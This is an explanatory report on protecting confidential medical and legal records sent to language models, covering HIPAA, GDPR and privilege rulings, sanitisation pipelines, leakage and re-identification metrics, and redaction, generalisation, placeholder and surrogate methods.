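# Privacy and usefulness when language models process confidential medical and legal documents, and how to measure both

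## Why confidential records are altered before a language model sees them

A language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. People use language models to summarise long documents and answer questions about them, and the most capable ones mostly run on machines owned by an outside company, the provider. Hospitals and law firms would like to use language models on confidential records, which law or professional duty obliges them to keep secret. Some therefore remove, replace or encrypt the details that point to a person before they send a record to the provider. Others run a model on their own machines and send nothing. Altering the text can make the model's answer worse, and whoever chooses the method needs to know how much worse and whether the difference matters.

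A hospital might want a discharge summary, the letter that tells a patient's family doctor what happened on the ward, which medicines changed and what should happen next, drawn from some forty pages of nursing notes, test results and drug charts. A partner at a law firm might want a two-page summary of a ninety-page commercial lease, covering the rent, the repairs and the dates on which the tenant may leave. The same firm might also want a summary of a case file that contains witness statements, medical reports and the firm's own memoranda on strategy.

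### What leaves the building

Along with the record, the provider receives the doctor's or lawyer's instructions, every follow-up question, and the details of the account that sent them. The provider's machines also produce the answer, so the provider can keep a copy of it. For the law firm, the questions may be more sensitive than the document. A copy of the lease may be in a public registry, but nobody outside the firm knows that its client is looking for a way out before a sale closes.

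Who can later read the text sent to a model depends largely on the contract and the settings. Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026) points out that the default settings of some tools may let the provider retain prompts, review them or use them for training. If the provider retains the text, its staff may see it, intruders have another place to steal it from, and a court can ask for it. According to the National Law Review's *Your AI Conversations Are Not Privileged* (2026), a federal judge in New York found that 20 million ChatGPT conversation logs were likely subject to compelled production in the copyright litigation against OpenAI. In *Assini v Hayward* (2026), a business dispute on Long Island, the plaintiffs subpoenaed OpenAI for an opponent's prompts, uploads and outputs, but Judge Fischer quashed the subpoena.

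Keeping files on one's own computer does not protect them if the program that reads them sends their text to a remote model. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) reports a ruling of 2 December 2026 in a trademark case, Airbnb v. Tillman. Alan Tillman, who was defending himself, gave OpenAI's Codex agent access to Airbnb's confidential files. He argued that he had uploaded nothing, since the files stayed on his own drive. Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland ruled that he had violated the court's protective order, which limits what litigants may do with the documents they obtain from each other. The order's clause on AI required him to first certify in writing certain safeguards on deletion, access and security, and he had not done so.

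### The duties on hospitals

In the United States, the main rule for hospitals is the Privacy Rule under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996. It allows a hospital to send an unaltered record to a model provider for treatment or for the hospital's own operations if the provider signs a business associate agreement, a contract that binds it to protect the data. Without that contract or the patient's written authorisation, the hospital must first de-identify the record.

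The rule offers two ways to do this. A qualified expert may determine, and document, that the risk of identification is very small. Otherwise the hospital may use the "safe harbor" method and remove 18 categories of identifier, an identifier being a detail that points to one person by itself:

- names; places smaller than a state; and dates more exact than a year, together with ages over 89
- telephone numbers, fax numbers, email addresses, web addresses and IP addresses
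- social security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers
- vehicle identifiers and device identifiers
- biometric identifiers such as fingerprints, and full-face photographs
- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code

These categories cover the patient's relatives, employers and household members as well as the patient. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. That condition matters because the list leaves out most quasi-identifiers, which are details that identify a person only in combination, such as an occupation or a rare diagnosis.

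Removing dates harms a discharge summary more than removing any other category of identifier. If the date for stopping an antibiotic is blank, the doctor reading the summary doesn't know when the patient should stop taking it. The rule allows the hospital to keep a code for restoring identities, provided that the hospital does not derive the code from information about the patient or disclose how to reverse it. A label such as [PERSON-1] meets the first condition, but the patient's initials do not.

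The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. Data are pseudonymised when nobody can attribute them to a particular person without additional information, which the holder keeps separately and secures. An example is a clinical note with labels in place of identifying details, and a locked table that matches the labels to those details. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, which relate to no identifiable person.

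It was long disputed whether the labelled note is still personal data for a provider that has never seen the table. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed this in September 2025, in a case that arose from the failure of a Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that handles failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors and passed some of them in pseudonymised form to the consultancy Deloitte. Only the SRB held the information that linked comments to people, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data*. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) establishes that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data for everyone, because pseudonymisation may, depending on the circumstances, prevent a recipient from identifying anyone. The court set aside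 the lower court's judgment and sent the case back without finding that Deloitte's copy was anonymous.

The ruling interprets a regulation for EU institutions, but Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) explains that the findings carry over to the GDPR, which defines personal data in essentially the same way. If a European hospital sends pseudonymised text to a provider that cannot realistically identify the patients, the text may not be personal data for the provider. It is still personal data for the hospital, which has the table that identifies them. The hospital must also still tell patients who will receive their information, because the court judged that duty from the point of view of the body that collected the data, at the time of collection.

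Regulators have since taken up the same relative test. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) put its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) out for consultation in July 2026. Under the draft, one dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (Tar, 2026) describes a September proposal among member states to write a similar rule into the GDPR.

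### Lawyers' confidentiality and privilege

A lawyer's duty of confidentiality is broader than either of these regimes. Under Rule 1.6 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which most US states follow in some version, it covers all information relating to the representation of a client, whether or not the information names anyone. The commentary to the rule lets a lawyer discuss a matter with outsiders as a hypothetical, as long as there is no reasonable likelihood that the listener could identify the client or the situation. That is close to a legal standard for sanitised text, meaning the record after alteration. It is a demanding standard, because people may recognise a well-known dispute even with the names removed. In *Can Small-Firm Lawyers Use AI Without Compromising Client Confidentiality?*, Diab (2026) describes small-firm lawyers who find ChatGPT and Claude useful but do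 not know whether they may upload client documents at all.

Attorney-client privilege is separate from the lawyer's duty of confidentiality. It lets the client refuse to disclose communications with the lawyer, even to a court. A related American doctrine, work product, protects material prepared in anticipation of litigation. Sharing the material with the wrong person can forfeit either protection, and in 2026 American courts began to decide whether a chatbot's provider is such a person.

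Bradley Heppner, an executive facing fraud charges in New York, used Anthropic's Claude on his own initiative to write reports on his possible defence, and later shared them with his lawyers. Federal agents seized about 31 of these documents when they searched his home in November 2025. The prosecutors agreed not to read them until the court had ruled on privilege. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) ruled in February that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work product doctrine protected the documents, so the government could read them.

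Judge Rakoff reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, that Heppner had not used it to obtain legal advice, and that the exchanges were not confidential, because the privacy policy then in force let Anthropic train on users' inputs and disclose data to third parties, including government authorities. The work product claim failed because Heppner's lawyers had neither written the documents nor asked for them. The judge added that Claude might arguably have counted as the lawyer's agent if they had told Heppner to use it. DLA Piper (2026) reads the decision narrowly, as applying to a non-lawyer using a public tool whose provider disclaimed any expectation of privacy. But the opinion goes further in a footnote, where Rakoff concludes that Heppner waived privilege in anything his lawyers had told him if he typed it into Claude.

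A Texas court reached the opposite result on work product on 3 June 2026. In Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital, Judge Grant Dorfman held that an executive's ChatGPT conversations about his company's lawsuit were protected. Haynes Boone's *Texas Business Court* (2026) explains that the Texas rule protects material prepared "by or for a party", even if no lawyer was involved, and that a party waives the protection only by disclosing the material to an adversary or in a way that makes an adversary substantially more likely to get it. The judge still ordered the company to identify every document from the other side that it had put into ChatGPT. ACEDS's *Your Protective Order Wasn’t Written for ChatGPT* (2026) cautions that the ruling is a brief minute entry and rests on unusually broad state wording, so the same facts in federal court would look like Heppner's case.

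Judges in New York also disagree with each other. Judge Fischer, who sits in a New York state court, quashed the subpoena to OpenAI the day after the Texas ruling, and she preferred the reasoning of a federal court in Colorado to Judge Rakoff's. The litigant before her was representing himself, which makes it easier to treat his notes like a lawyer's.

None of these rulings concerned a firm that sends a client's file to a provider under a contract that forbids training and disclosure. Haynes Boone noted in June that no court had yet decided whether such a contract changes the outcome. Altering the text can hide the client's identity from the provider's staff or an intruder, but an opponent who obtains a strategy memorandum in a known case can still read the strategy with the names removed.

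### The general pipeline

Most methods that alter the text follow the same sequence, called the pipeline, from the original record to the finished answer. Suppose the hospital's notes contain this invented passage: "Ruth Lindqvist, 71, a retired harbour pilot from Duluth, came in on 3 March with a bleeding ulcer while taking warfarin. Her daughter Karin manages her tablets."

1. **Detect.** Software on the hospital's own machines looks for sensitive details. Here it marks the two names, the town and the date.
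2. **Alter.** The software replaces each detail and records the change in a table that stays in the hospital. The passage now begins "[PERSON-1], 71, a retired harbour pilot from [PLACE-1]".
3. **Send.** The altered text goes to the provider with the request for a summary.
4. **Answer.** The model writes the summary with the labels in it: "Warfarin stopped. [PERSON-2] to collect new tablets."
5. **Restore.** The hospital's software looks up each label in the table and puts the original back, so that the family doctor reads "Karin to collect new tablets."

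Errors can occur at every step. The detector left "retired harbour pilot" in place, which could identify the patient because probably few 71-year-old women in Duluth fit that description. A detector can also remove too much, such as the "Parkinson" in "Parkinson's disease" if it mistakes the word for a surname. The model may drop a label or attach it to the wrong person. If it attaches the label to the wrong person, the restoration step will insert a real name in the wrong place, which looks more convincing than a stray label would. In the law firm's lease, suppose the tenant is Bramley Foods and Mr Bramley personally guarantees the rent. If the software gives both the same label, the summary may omit him and report that the tenant guarantees its own debt.

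Some methods skip steps. A hospital that permanently blanks out details has nothing to restore, and one that runs the model itself may not alter the records at all.

### Privacy, utility and adequacy

Leakage is sensitive information that someone can still read in, or infer from, the sanitised text or the model's answer. Privacy here means the absence of leakage, and measuring it requires assumptions about who is looking and what they already know.

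Utility is how good the answer is on a stated measure, such as the share of required facts that a summary gives correctly. Utility loss is the score of the answer from the unaltered record minus that of the answer from the pipeline, using the same measure and model.

Most methods have a setting that makes them stricter or more lenient, such as how many kinds of detail to remove. Each setting gives one amount of leakage and one amount of utility, which can be plotted as a point on a graph. Connecting the points gives the method's trade-off curve. Let L(s) and U(s) be the leakage and utility at setting s. Setting s is better than setting t if it improves one without worsening the other, meaning that L(s) ≤ L(t) and U(s) ≥ U(t), with at least one inequality strict. The invented figures below show two methods, A and B, on a task where the unaltered record scores 95.

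| Method and setting | Identifying details still recoverable | Required facts correct |
|---|---|---|
| A, lenient | 30% | 94% |
| A, medium | 8% | 85% |
| A, strict | 2% | 70% |
| B, medium | 8% | 91% |
| B, strict | 2% | 66% |

At medium strictness B is better, since it leaks as much as A and keeps six more facts in every hundred. At the strict setting A is better. B's medium setting leaks much less than A's lenient one but is slightly less useful, so someone has to decide whether the added privacy justifies the loss. Testing each method at a single setting can therefore easily mislead. A comparison of only the strict settings would have ranked A first, and a hospital willing to accept 8% leakage would have chosen the worse tool.

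An answer is adequate if a clinician or lawyer could properly rely on it for the task at hand. This is a yes-or-no judgement about a particular use, and it depends on which facts are wrong as well as how many. Utility is a matter of degree, usually averaged over many documents, and utility loss compares the altered record with the unaltered one. B's medium setting loses four points against the unaltered record. The doctor may not care if those points are missing street addresses, but a summary with the same score could kill someone if the missing facts include the instruction to stop warfarin.

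A pipeline with zero utility loss can still be inadequate. The model may omit the warfarin instruction just as often when it reads the original notes, so the summary is unsafe even though altering the notes did not make it worse. Conversely, a lease summary that loses several points because it calls the parties "landlord" and "tenant" may still meet the partner's needs.

The law and the record holder's own duties set the maximum acceptable leakage, and the task sets the minimum acceptable utility, provided that the measure of utility reflects the errors that matter. If no point on a method's curve meets both limits, the hospital has no acceptable setting for it, even if the method outperforms the alternatives.

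## What counts as privacy in a document and how leakage is measured

A confidential record can leak several kinds of information, and a method that hides one may leave the others exposed. A reader might find an identifier, such as a record number, or work out who the person is from quasi-identifiers. A reader might also learn sensitive content, such as a diagnosis or a settlement sum, or discover that a particular person's record was used, for instance to train a model.

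Software has removed every name from two invented documents. The first is the note on the 71-year-old harbour pilot from Duluth, this time with her hospital record number at the top and a remark that she drinks a bottle of wine a day and does not want her daughter to know. The second, from a law firm's file, concerns an anaesthetist at the only hospital on an island who claims that her employer dismissed her for reporting a colleague. It includes the court's case number and her lawyer's note that she would settle for £180,000.

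| What a reader could learn | Clinical note without names | Court file without names |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Record number, which leads hospital staff straight to her | Case number, which leads anyone to the court's register |
| Quasi-identifiers | Age, former job and town | Job, island and type of dispute |
| Sensitive content | Her drinking, and what she hides from her daughter | The sum she would accept |
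| Use of the record | That her note helped train a model that predicts alcohol-related illness | That her file helped train a model on whistleblowing claims |

Software can easily delete the two numbers. The sensitive content usually has to stay, because a model cannot summarise a drinking problem that has been removed from the text. The hospital therefore relies mostly on breaking the link between the content and the patient. Breaking that link does not help the law firm against an opponent who already knows the case, as with the strategy memorandum.

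Quasi-identifiers are common even in de-identified text. Baroud, Raithel and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond De-Identification*, examined 100 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a research collection of de-identified American hospital records. Two annotators marked indirect identifiers in nine categories, considering relatives and hospital staff as possible readers as well as strangers. They marked 6,199 passages, about 62 per summary. Nearly two thirds were expressions of time, such as "postoperative day 5", which rarely identify anyone on their own. Only 99 described the circumstances of an injury or incident, such as a car crash that a reader could look up in the local news.

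The researchers then trained a small language model to find these passages. In the test set, it found 97% of time expressions but only 23% of the 30 passages about circumstances. Its overall recall was 93% because most of the passages were time expressions. Baroud and colleagues did not try to re-identify any patients, so their counts measure how much material an attacker would have but not how often an attack would succeed.

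### Recall and the share of private text that survives

The usual measure of a detector is its recall, the share of identifiers in the text that it finds:

recall = found ÷ (found + missed)

Researchers test detectors on notes in which people have marked the identifiers by hand. Identifiers that the annotators miss make a detector look better than it is. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 100 children's cancer notes from a Texas hospital, in which annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. The language models also removed 414 items that the annotators had not marked, such as abbreviations for the hospital and codes for its operating rooms. An expert reviewed 49 of these and judged all to be genuine identifiers.

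The researchers corrected the answer key for the ten notes where the models and annotators disagreed most. On those notes, the recall of the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell from 0.972 to 0.847 under the same instructions. The drop would probably be smaller across all 100 notes, since the other 90 had less disagreement. Dates made up 72% of the marked identifiers, so a detector that is good at dates can have high overall recall while missing many pager numbers.

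Recall measured at one hospital may not hold at another. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a detector trained on a different collection that found only 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes. Older tools that look words up in dictionaries found 97%.

Recall also excludes quasi-identifiers that are not in the answer key, so leaving in "retired harbour pilot" does not lower it. A detector that blanked out the entire note would have perfect recall, so researchers also report precision, the share of removals that were correct. In the Texas study, DeepSeek V3.2 had higher recall than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (98.3% against 96.0%), but it made 2,264 removals that were wrong according to the answer key, compared with 679 for Claude.

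A related measure is the share of the original document's private tokens (words or word fragments) that remain after a tool has removed private details. It gives partial credit when a tool removes most of an address but leaves the street name. It also gives more weight to long details than short ones, so a remaining surname may barely change the result. *PrivacyGuard* (2026) reports a similar measure, counted in characters, for a tool that removes personal details before text goes to a remote model. In a test on English addresses, only 4.3% of the private characters remained, but the tool left about 10% of the addresses at least partly exposed.

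When there is no hand-marked answer key, researchers sometimes count leaks with a second detector, as in *Privacy-Preserving Text Sanitization for Distributed Agents Collaboration via Disentangled Representations* (2026). This takes little work, but anything both detectors miss is counted as safe.

### From one identifier to a whole document

One measure of leakage is the share of documents that still contain at least one identifier. A note with nine names removed and one left in counts as a failure because it still discloses a name. This share can be high even when recall is high. If a detector finds each identifier independently with probability r, the probability that it finds all n identifiers in a note is rⁿ. With r = 0.91 and n = 10, that is about 0.39, so about 61% of such notes leak something.

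| Recall per identifier | Clean notes, 2 identifiers each | Clean notes, 10 each | Clean notes, 53 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 83% | 39% | 0.7% |
| 0.96 | 92% | 66% | 11% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 90% | 59% |
| 0.995 | 99% | 95% | 77% |

The Texas notes averaged 53 identifiers each. A hospital needs a detector with a recall of about 0.995 to catch every identifier in 95% of notes that contain ten.

The formula's predictions can be close even though real detectors do not miss identifiers independently. Dorémus, Russon and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification*, tested three models on 3,000 emergency department notes from Bordeaux, of which 935 contained identifiers, about two each. The best model, Mistral 7B, had a recall of 0.9625 per identifier. The formula predicts that it would remove every identifier from 92.5% of the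 935 notes, and it did so for 93.3%. For Llama 2 7B, with a recall of 0.804, the formula predicts 64%, and the actual figure was 69%.

The models beat the formula partly because their misses cluster in the same notes. Mistral 7B failed on 63 notes, and it missed every identifier in 29 of them because it labeled those notes as having none. Clustering leaves more notes clean, but the notes that fail expose more identifiers. Repeated names have the opposite effect. If a surname appears ten times and the detector misses it once, recall for that name is 90%, but the reader still learns the name.

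The any-leak measure does not distinguish serious leaks from minor ones. Of the 63 failures in Bordeaux, 44 involved places, mostly the names of health or social care facilities, and only one exposed a patient's name. *Privasis* (2026) uses a stricter version, in which a record passes only if nothing leaks and everything that was supposed to stay is still there, so a tool cannot pass by deleting the text. It also tests whether a language model can guess removed details from the sanitised text.

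### What an attacker can work out

An attacker's recovery rate is the share of hidden identities or facts that the attacker correctly infers from the sanitised text. In recent research the attacker is usually a language model. Unlike recall, the recovery rate can reflect leaks through quasi-identifiers that nobody marked. But it depends on the attacker, and it means little without a baseline, since anyone can guess a patient's sex correctly about half the time.

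Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, correct for what an attacker could guess without the text. If the attacker gives the true answer probability π before reading the text and p afterward, the leakage is (p − π) ÷ (1 − π), with negative values set to zero. For example, if the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8, it has increased by 0.3 out of a possible 0.5, so the leakage is 0.6.

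They then showed how this score can be misleading. They edited medical exam vignettes so that each word revealing a patient's sex became its opposite, such as "he" becoming "she" and "wife" becoming "husband". The attacker guessed wrong about most patients, so this version ranked as the most private of those scored on the same vignettes. But when the researchers told the attacker about the swap, the average probability it gave to the true sex rose from 0.25 to 0.77, which showed that the edited text still contained the information. In *Sanitization or Deception?*, Paudel, Mandal and colleagues make the related point that an attacker who becomes confident of a wrong answer has been deceived, and someone may still act on that answer. They therefore measure the attacker's confidence as well as its accuracy.

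Measured privacy also depends on which model is used as the attacker. When Duong and colleagues repeated 504 comparisons between sanitised texts with different families of model as the attacker, 124 results changed. Only five changes reversed which text was judged more private. In the other 119, a statistically clear difference appeared or disappeared.

The best-known test of this kind for medical text is in *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025). They used a collection of chatbot conversations and the patient descriptions in MedQA, a set of questions from American medical licensing exams. A language model split each original record into single claims, such as "the patient smokes". The attacker received three randomly chosen, reworded claims from a record and searched the sanitised collection for the closest match. A model then checked how many of the original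 record's claims the matched record supported.

After Microsoft's commercial Azure AI detector of personal information had processed the medical records, the attacker still matched 79% of them correctly, compared with 92% of the unaltered records. By the researchers' measure, 74% of the information was still available, compared with 85% in the unaltered text, so the tool made little difference. A more aggressive method, in which GPT-4o repeatedly guessed personal attributes and rewrote the text to hide them, reduced the information available to 47% and correct matches to 54%.

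The 74% is the share of all the information in a record, including symptoms and test results, not the share of patients the attacker identified. The Azure tool is not designed to remove symptoms or test results. Exam vignettes also rarely name the patient, so a detector of names and addresses finds little to remove. The sanitised descriptions remained useful for the same reason. A model answered 67% of the exam questions correctly with them and 69% with the originals. The study is stronger evidence that someone who knows a few facts about a patient can find the right record and read the rest.

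Xin and colleagues also scored privacy with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the wording two texts share in the same order. The Azure output scored 0.73 out of 1 for privacy, but the unaltered text scored 0.71. The unaltered text scored so high mainly because the ROUGE-based search often failed to find the right record when the attacker's facts were worded differently, and low overlap with the wrong record then counted as privacy.

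### Whether someone's record was used

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a clinic trains a model only on notes from patients with HIV, anyone who shows that a person's note was in the training data learns that person's diagnosis.

Sarkar, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *De-identification is not enough*, trained a model to assign diagnosis and procedure codes, using 8,066 de-identified discharge summaries from MIMIC-III. Their attacker has a copy of a person's note, de-identifies it, gives it to the model and uses the output to judge whether the model was trained on it. Such attacks work because models tend to fit their training examples better than new ones. The attacker's advantage is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Random guessing gives 0, and their best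 attack reached 0.47. Halving the training set and shortening the notes reduced the advantage to 0.36, but also lowered a combined measure of the model's coding precision and recall from 0.71 to 0.64.

If half the notes an attacker tests were in the training data, an advantage of 0.47 means that about 74% of the attacker's judgements are right. The attack is much weaker if only one in a hundred was. For example, an attack with this advantage might flag 60% of the training notes and 13% of the others. Among 10,000 notes, 100 of them from the training data, it would flag 60 training notes and 1,287 others, so fewer than one in twenty flagged notes would be from the training data.

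Vakili and Dalianis earlier found that membership inference attacks succeed equally often whether or not names in the training text have been replaced, and concluded that these attacks are a poor way to measure the benefit of replacing names. Sarkar and colleagues concluded from the same result that replacing names does not hide whether a note was in the training data. Both conclusions can be true, because replacing names hides the patient's identity from a reader who does not already have the note.

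The attack applies only to models trained on the records. A hospital can avoid it by sending notes under a contract that forbids the provider from training on them, if the provider keeps to the contract. Later research has paid more attention to what a capable model can infer from the sanitised text itself, which the provider receives even when the contract forbids training.

### Sensitive facts in the answer

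Leakage can also occur in the model's answer. This matters when the people who read the answer are not entitled to the whole record, such as an outside contractor arranging a patient's transport. *MedPriv-Bench* (Guan, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) measures this leakage with 2,938 medical questions. A language model added invented sensitive facts to published case reports, for example, that a patient lived in a car and had no refrigerator for her injections. Another model then wrote a clinical question that was easier to answer well with those facts. The ideal answer uses the facts without stating them, for example by recommending "proper medication storage".

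On 738 test questions, an automatic judge scored each answer's usefulness from 0 to 5, and a second model checked which inserted facts the answer revealed. The two leakage measures are the share of all inserted facts that leaked and the share of answers that leaked at least one.

| Model | Usefulness (of 5) | Facts leaked | Answers with any leak | Answers with any leak, when told to protect privacy |
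|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 4.89 | 57.1% | 70.2% | 54.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.71 | 80.0% | 89.0% | 61.4% |
| Med42-v2-70B, a medical model | 4.54 | 77.6% | 89.2% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.14 | 97.0% | 98.4% | 93.2% |

GPT-5-nano gave the most useful answers but revealed more than half of the sensitive facts. Telling it to protect privacy barely reduced the usefulness of its answers. Also limiting them to 100 words reduced the share of answers with any leak from 54.6% to 14.8%, while usefulness fell from 4.88 to 4.53. Much of the leakage apparently came from unnecessary detail.

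The exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern. Nursing research students checked 350 answers from seven models and found that 35.5% of the facts had leaked, whereas the automatic judge counted 55.4%. For GPT-5-nano, the judge's count was too low instead, at 19.8% against the students' 29.6%. Both figures are far below the 57.1% the judge found on the full test, so the ranking of the models is uncertain too.

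The test also counts as leaks some disclosures that a clinician would want. A nurse planning the discharge of a patient who lives in a car needs to know that the patient has no refrigerator, and she might not learn that from "ensure proper medication storage". Whether a fact in an answer is a leak depends on who reads the answer. If the hospital is worried only about the model provider, the answer reveals little more, because the provider has already received the text the model used to write it.

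### What the attacker already knows

Each of these tests assumes an attacker with unusual knowledge. Xin and colleagues assume that the attacker has three facts from the record and knows that the record is in the collection. Sarkar and colleagues assume that the attacker has the note itself. In MedPriv-Bench, a model writes questions about secrets that have already been identified. A provider's employee who comes across one sanitised note has none of this knowledge and would have to start with a stranger's age and illness.

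Some evidence supports this objection. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (Deußer, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that used language models to try to re-identify people in Swiss court rulings. It found the risk was low where the courts had anonymised the rulings well. Xin and colleagues also checked how much an attacker could infer from the three facts alone, which was 20% for the medical records. Most of what their attacker learned therefore came from the sanitised text, but the attacker needed the three facts to find the right record.

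However, outsiders can sometimes find such facts themselves. Palacios and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which Latanya Sweeney matched 35 of 81 patients named in news reports to Washington State hospital records that had no names or addresses. A local news report of an accident can give the date, the hospital and the injury.

Language models with web search now do much of this work automatically. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) used public web pages about real people to generate 822 interview transcripts about their work, and removed the names. The five best attackers correctly named 47% to 48% of the interviewees. Some models named 15% to 28% without searching, from what they had learned in training. The attackers' confidence also indicated which guesses to trust, since 89% to 97% of high-confidence guesses by the six strongest were right. Masking names of people, places and organisations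 did not help much. In a sample of transcripts that attackers could identify, 85% were still identified by at least one attacker after masking.

Everyone in that test had a public web page, but most patients don't have one. Wen and Li tried 1,250 real anonymised interviews and could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. The true number may be higher, since they had no list of the interviewees' names to check against. A patient with no public profile is probably much safer than the 822 people with web pages, while a company director in a reported lawsuit may be just as exposed.

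Some attackers don't need to search for identifying details. A patient's relative already knows her age, her former job and the week she was in hospital. The opposing side in a lawsuit knows nearly everything in a law firm's file except the firm's advice and strategy, so law firms usually face attackers with extensive side information.

A leakage figure is easier to interpret if the tester states what the attacker knows and varies it. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) does this with 1,268 court records. The attacker has a profile of each case. The weakest version builds the profiles from basic details, a stronger one from keywords, and the strongest from the text of the case. The audit produces a set of candidate cases that contains the right one with a chosen probability. A set of one means the attacker has found the case, and a set of several hundred means the attacker has learned little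 about which case it is.

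## Ways to protect a record, from redaction to local and encrypted processing

Changing a record's text before sending it works with any provider's model, but the provider can read whatever remains. The table below shows five ways of changing the text, each applied to an invented clinical sentence and an invented lease clause. In the encrypted versions, the strings in angle brackets stand for the output of an encryption program.

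| Method | Clinical sentence | Lease clause |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Ruth Lindqvist, 71, a retired harbour pilot from Duluth, came in on 3 March with a bleeding ulcer while taking warfarin. | Bramley Foods may end this lease on 30 June 2029 by giving Halden Estates six months' notice, and Mr Bramley guarantees the rent of £84,000. |
| Redaction | [REMOVED], 71, a retired harbour pilot from [REMOVED], came in on [REMOVED] with a bleeding ulcer while taking warfarin. | [REMOVED] may end this lease on [REMOVED] by giving [REMOVED] six months' notice, and [REMOVED] guarantees the rent of [REMOVED]. |
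| Generalisation | A woman in her seventies, a retired transport worker from the Midwest, came in early in the year with a bleeding ulcer while taking a blood thinner. | A food company may end this lease in 2029 by giving the landlord several months' notice, and an individual guarantees the rent of under £100,000. |
| Numbered placeholders | [PERSON-1], 71, a retired harbour pilot from [PLACE-1], came in on [DATE-1] with a bleeding ulcer while taking warfarin. | [COMPANY-1] may end this lease on [DATE-1] by giving [COMPANY-2] six months' notice, and [PERSON-1] guarantees the rent of [AMOUNT-1]. |
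| Surrogates | Helen Strand, 71, a retired ferry captain from Toledo, came in on 9 April with a bleeding ulcer while taking warfarin. | Corley Mills may end this lease on 12 August 2031 by giving Westray Land six months' notice, and Mr Corley guarantees the rent of £91,000. |
| Deterministic encryption | ⟨x9Kq⟩ ⟨b2TmWz7pe⟩, ⟨7c⟩, a retired ⟨Vd41sRu⟩ ⟨nQ8ey⟩ from ⟨G3kzaL⟩, came in on ⟨w⟩ ⟨Yp6ho⟩ with a ⟨h7Ws2LqA⟩ ⟨t5JcN⟩ while taking ⟨R0mqXe2u⟩. | ⟨c8VnTe4⟩ ⟨Fo2r⟩ may end this ⟨p6Ydz⟩ on ⟨8s⟩ ⟨Jm3x⟩ ⟨u0Rb⟩ by giving ⟨K1wgEi⟩ ⟨z5QtoN⟩ ⟨a9D⟩ ⟨Xr7vl⟩ ⟨m4HcyS⟩, and Mr ⟨c8VnTe4⟩ guarantees the ⟨T6ke⟩ of ⟨B3nuq8⟩. |

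### What each replacement loses

Redaction removes the distinction between parties. If a lease clause reads "[REMOVED] shall repair the roof", the model cannot tell whether the landlord or the tenant must do it. One advantage of redaction is that the holder keeps no table of the original text that someone could steal.

Generalisation replaces a detail with a broader term, which can deal with quasi-identifiers such as "harbour pilot". But the broader term may omit what the reader needs. Vitamin K reverses the effect of warfarin but not that of newer blood thinners such as apixaban, so a doctor treating the bleeding has to know which drug the patient took. A tenant who knows only that the lease's break date falls in 2029 cannot work out when to give notice.

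In *Operationalizing the Motivated Intruder*, Grötzner and Tippe use a language model to replace identifying details with broader terms. The model follows a written codebook based on the GDPR. For example, it might turn "Project Titan" into "a strategic internal initiative". The goal is a description that fits at least five real people or organisations, a number the model estimates because nobody can count everyone who fits. By the researchers' measure, this neutralised 90% of the risks in text containing trade secrets, compared with less than 5% for pattern matching. They also found that in technical text, generalising an exact identifier, such as a company's own error code, makes an answer useless if it depends on that identifier. The same applies to a break date in a lease.

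Numbered placeholders keep the parties distinct but hide the values. The model can report that [COMPANY-1] may leave on [DATE-1], but it cannot calculate the last day for notice. If two hospital notes are dated [DATE-1] and [DATE-2], the model cannot tell how many days passed between them, or even which came first. The placeholders also hide the shared name that suggests Mr Bramley owns Bramley Foods.

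Some tools go further and leave the type out of the label. Gu, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *PromptGraph*, send labels such as [P1], so the provider cannot tell from the label whether it covers a town or a drug. Their main contribution is a rule for deciding what to hide. The tool gives each phrase a privacy score, based either on matching a known pattern or on how much harder it becomes to infer a sensitive attribute when the phrase is masked. "Harbour pilot" could score highly on the second test. The tool also estimates how much each phrase helps to make sense of the others. It hides a phrase only if

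privacy score − λ × (total strength of the links that hiding it would newly break) > 0,

where λ is a setting that gives more or less weight to usefulness. Suppose a phrase has a privacy score of 0.6 and links totalling 0.8. With λ = 0.5 the result is 0.2 and the tool hides the phrase. With λ = 1 the result is −0.2 and the phrase stays. A hospital that raises λ to get better answers therefore sends out some phrases that the tool itself rated as risky.

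Replacing personal details with realistic surrogates keeps the text fluent, and the model can calculate with invented dates as easily as with real ones. In *Anonymous-by-Construction*, Albanese, Ronco and D'Ippolito (2026) used locally run language models to replace personal details in customer-service chats with realistic alternatives of the same type. Their two models removed 99% of the marked details, whereas Microsoft's Presidio caught 56% and Google's Data Loss Prevention 65%. But the instructions required the models to replace every number, which would change the dose in a drug chart entry such as "warfarin 5 mg". A test on customer-service chats could not reveal this danger. The models also rewrote one message at a time, so a person who appears in two messages may get a different false name in each.

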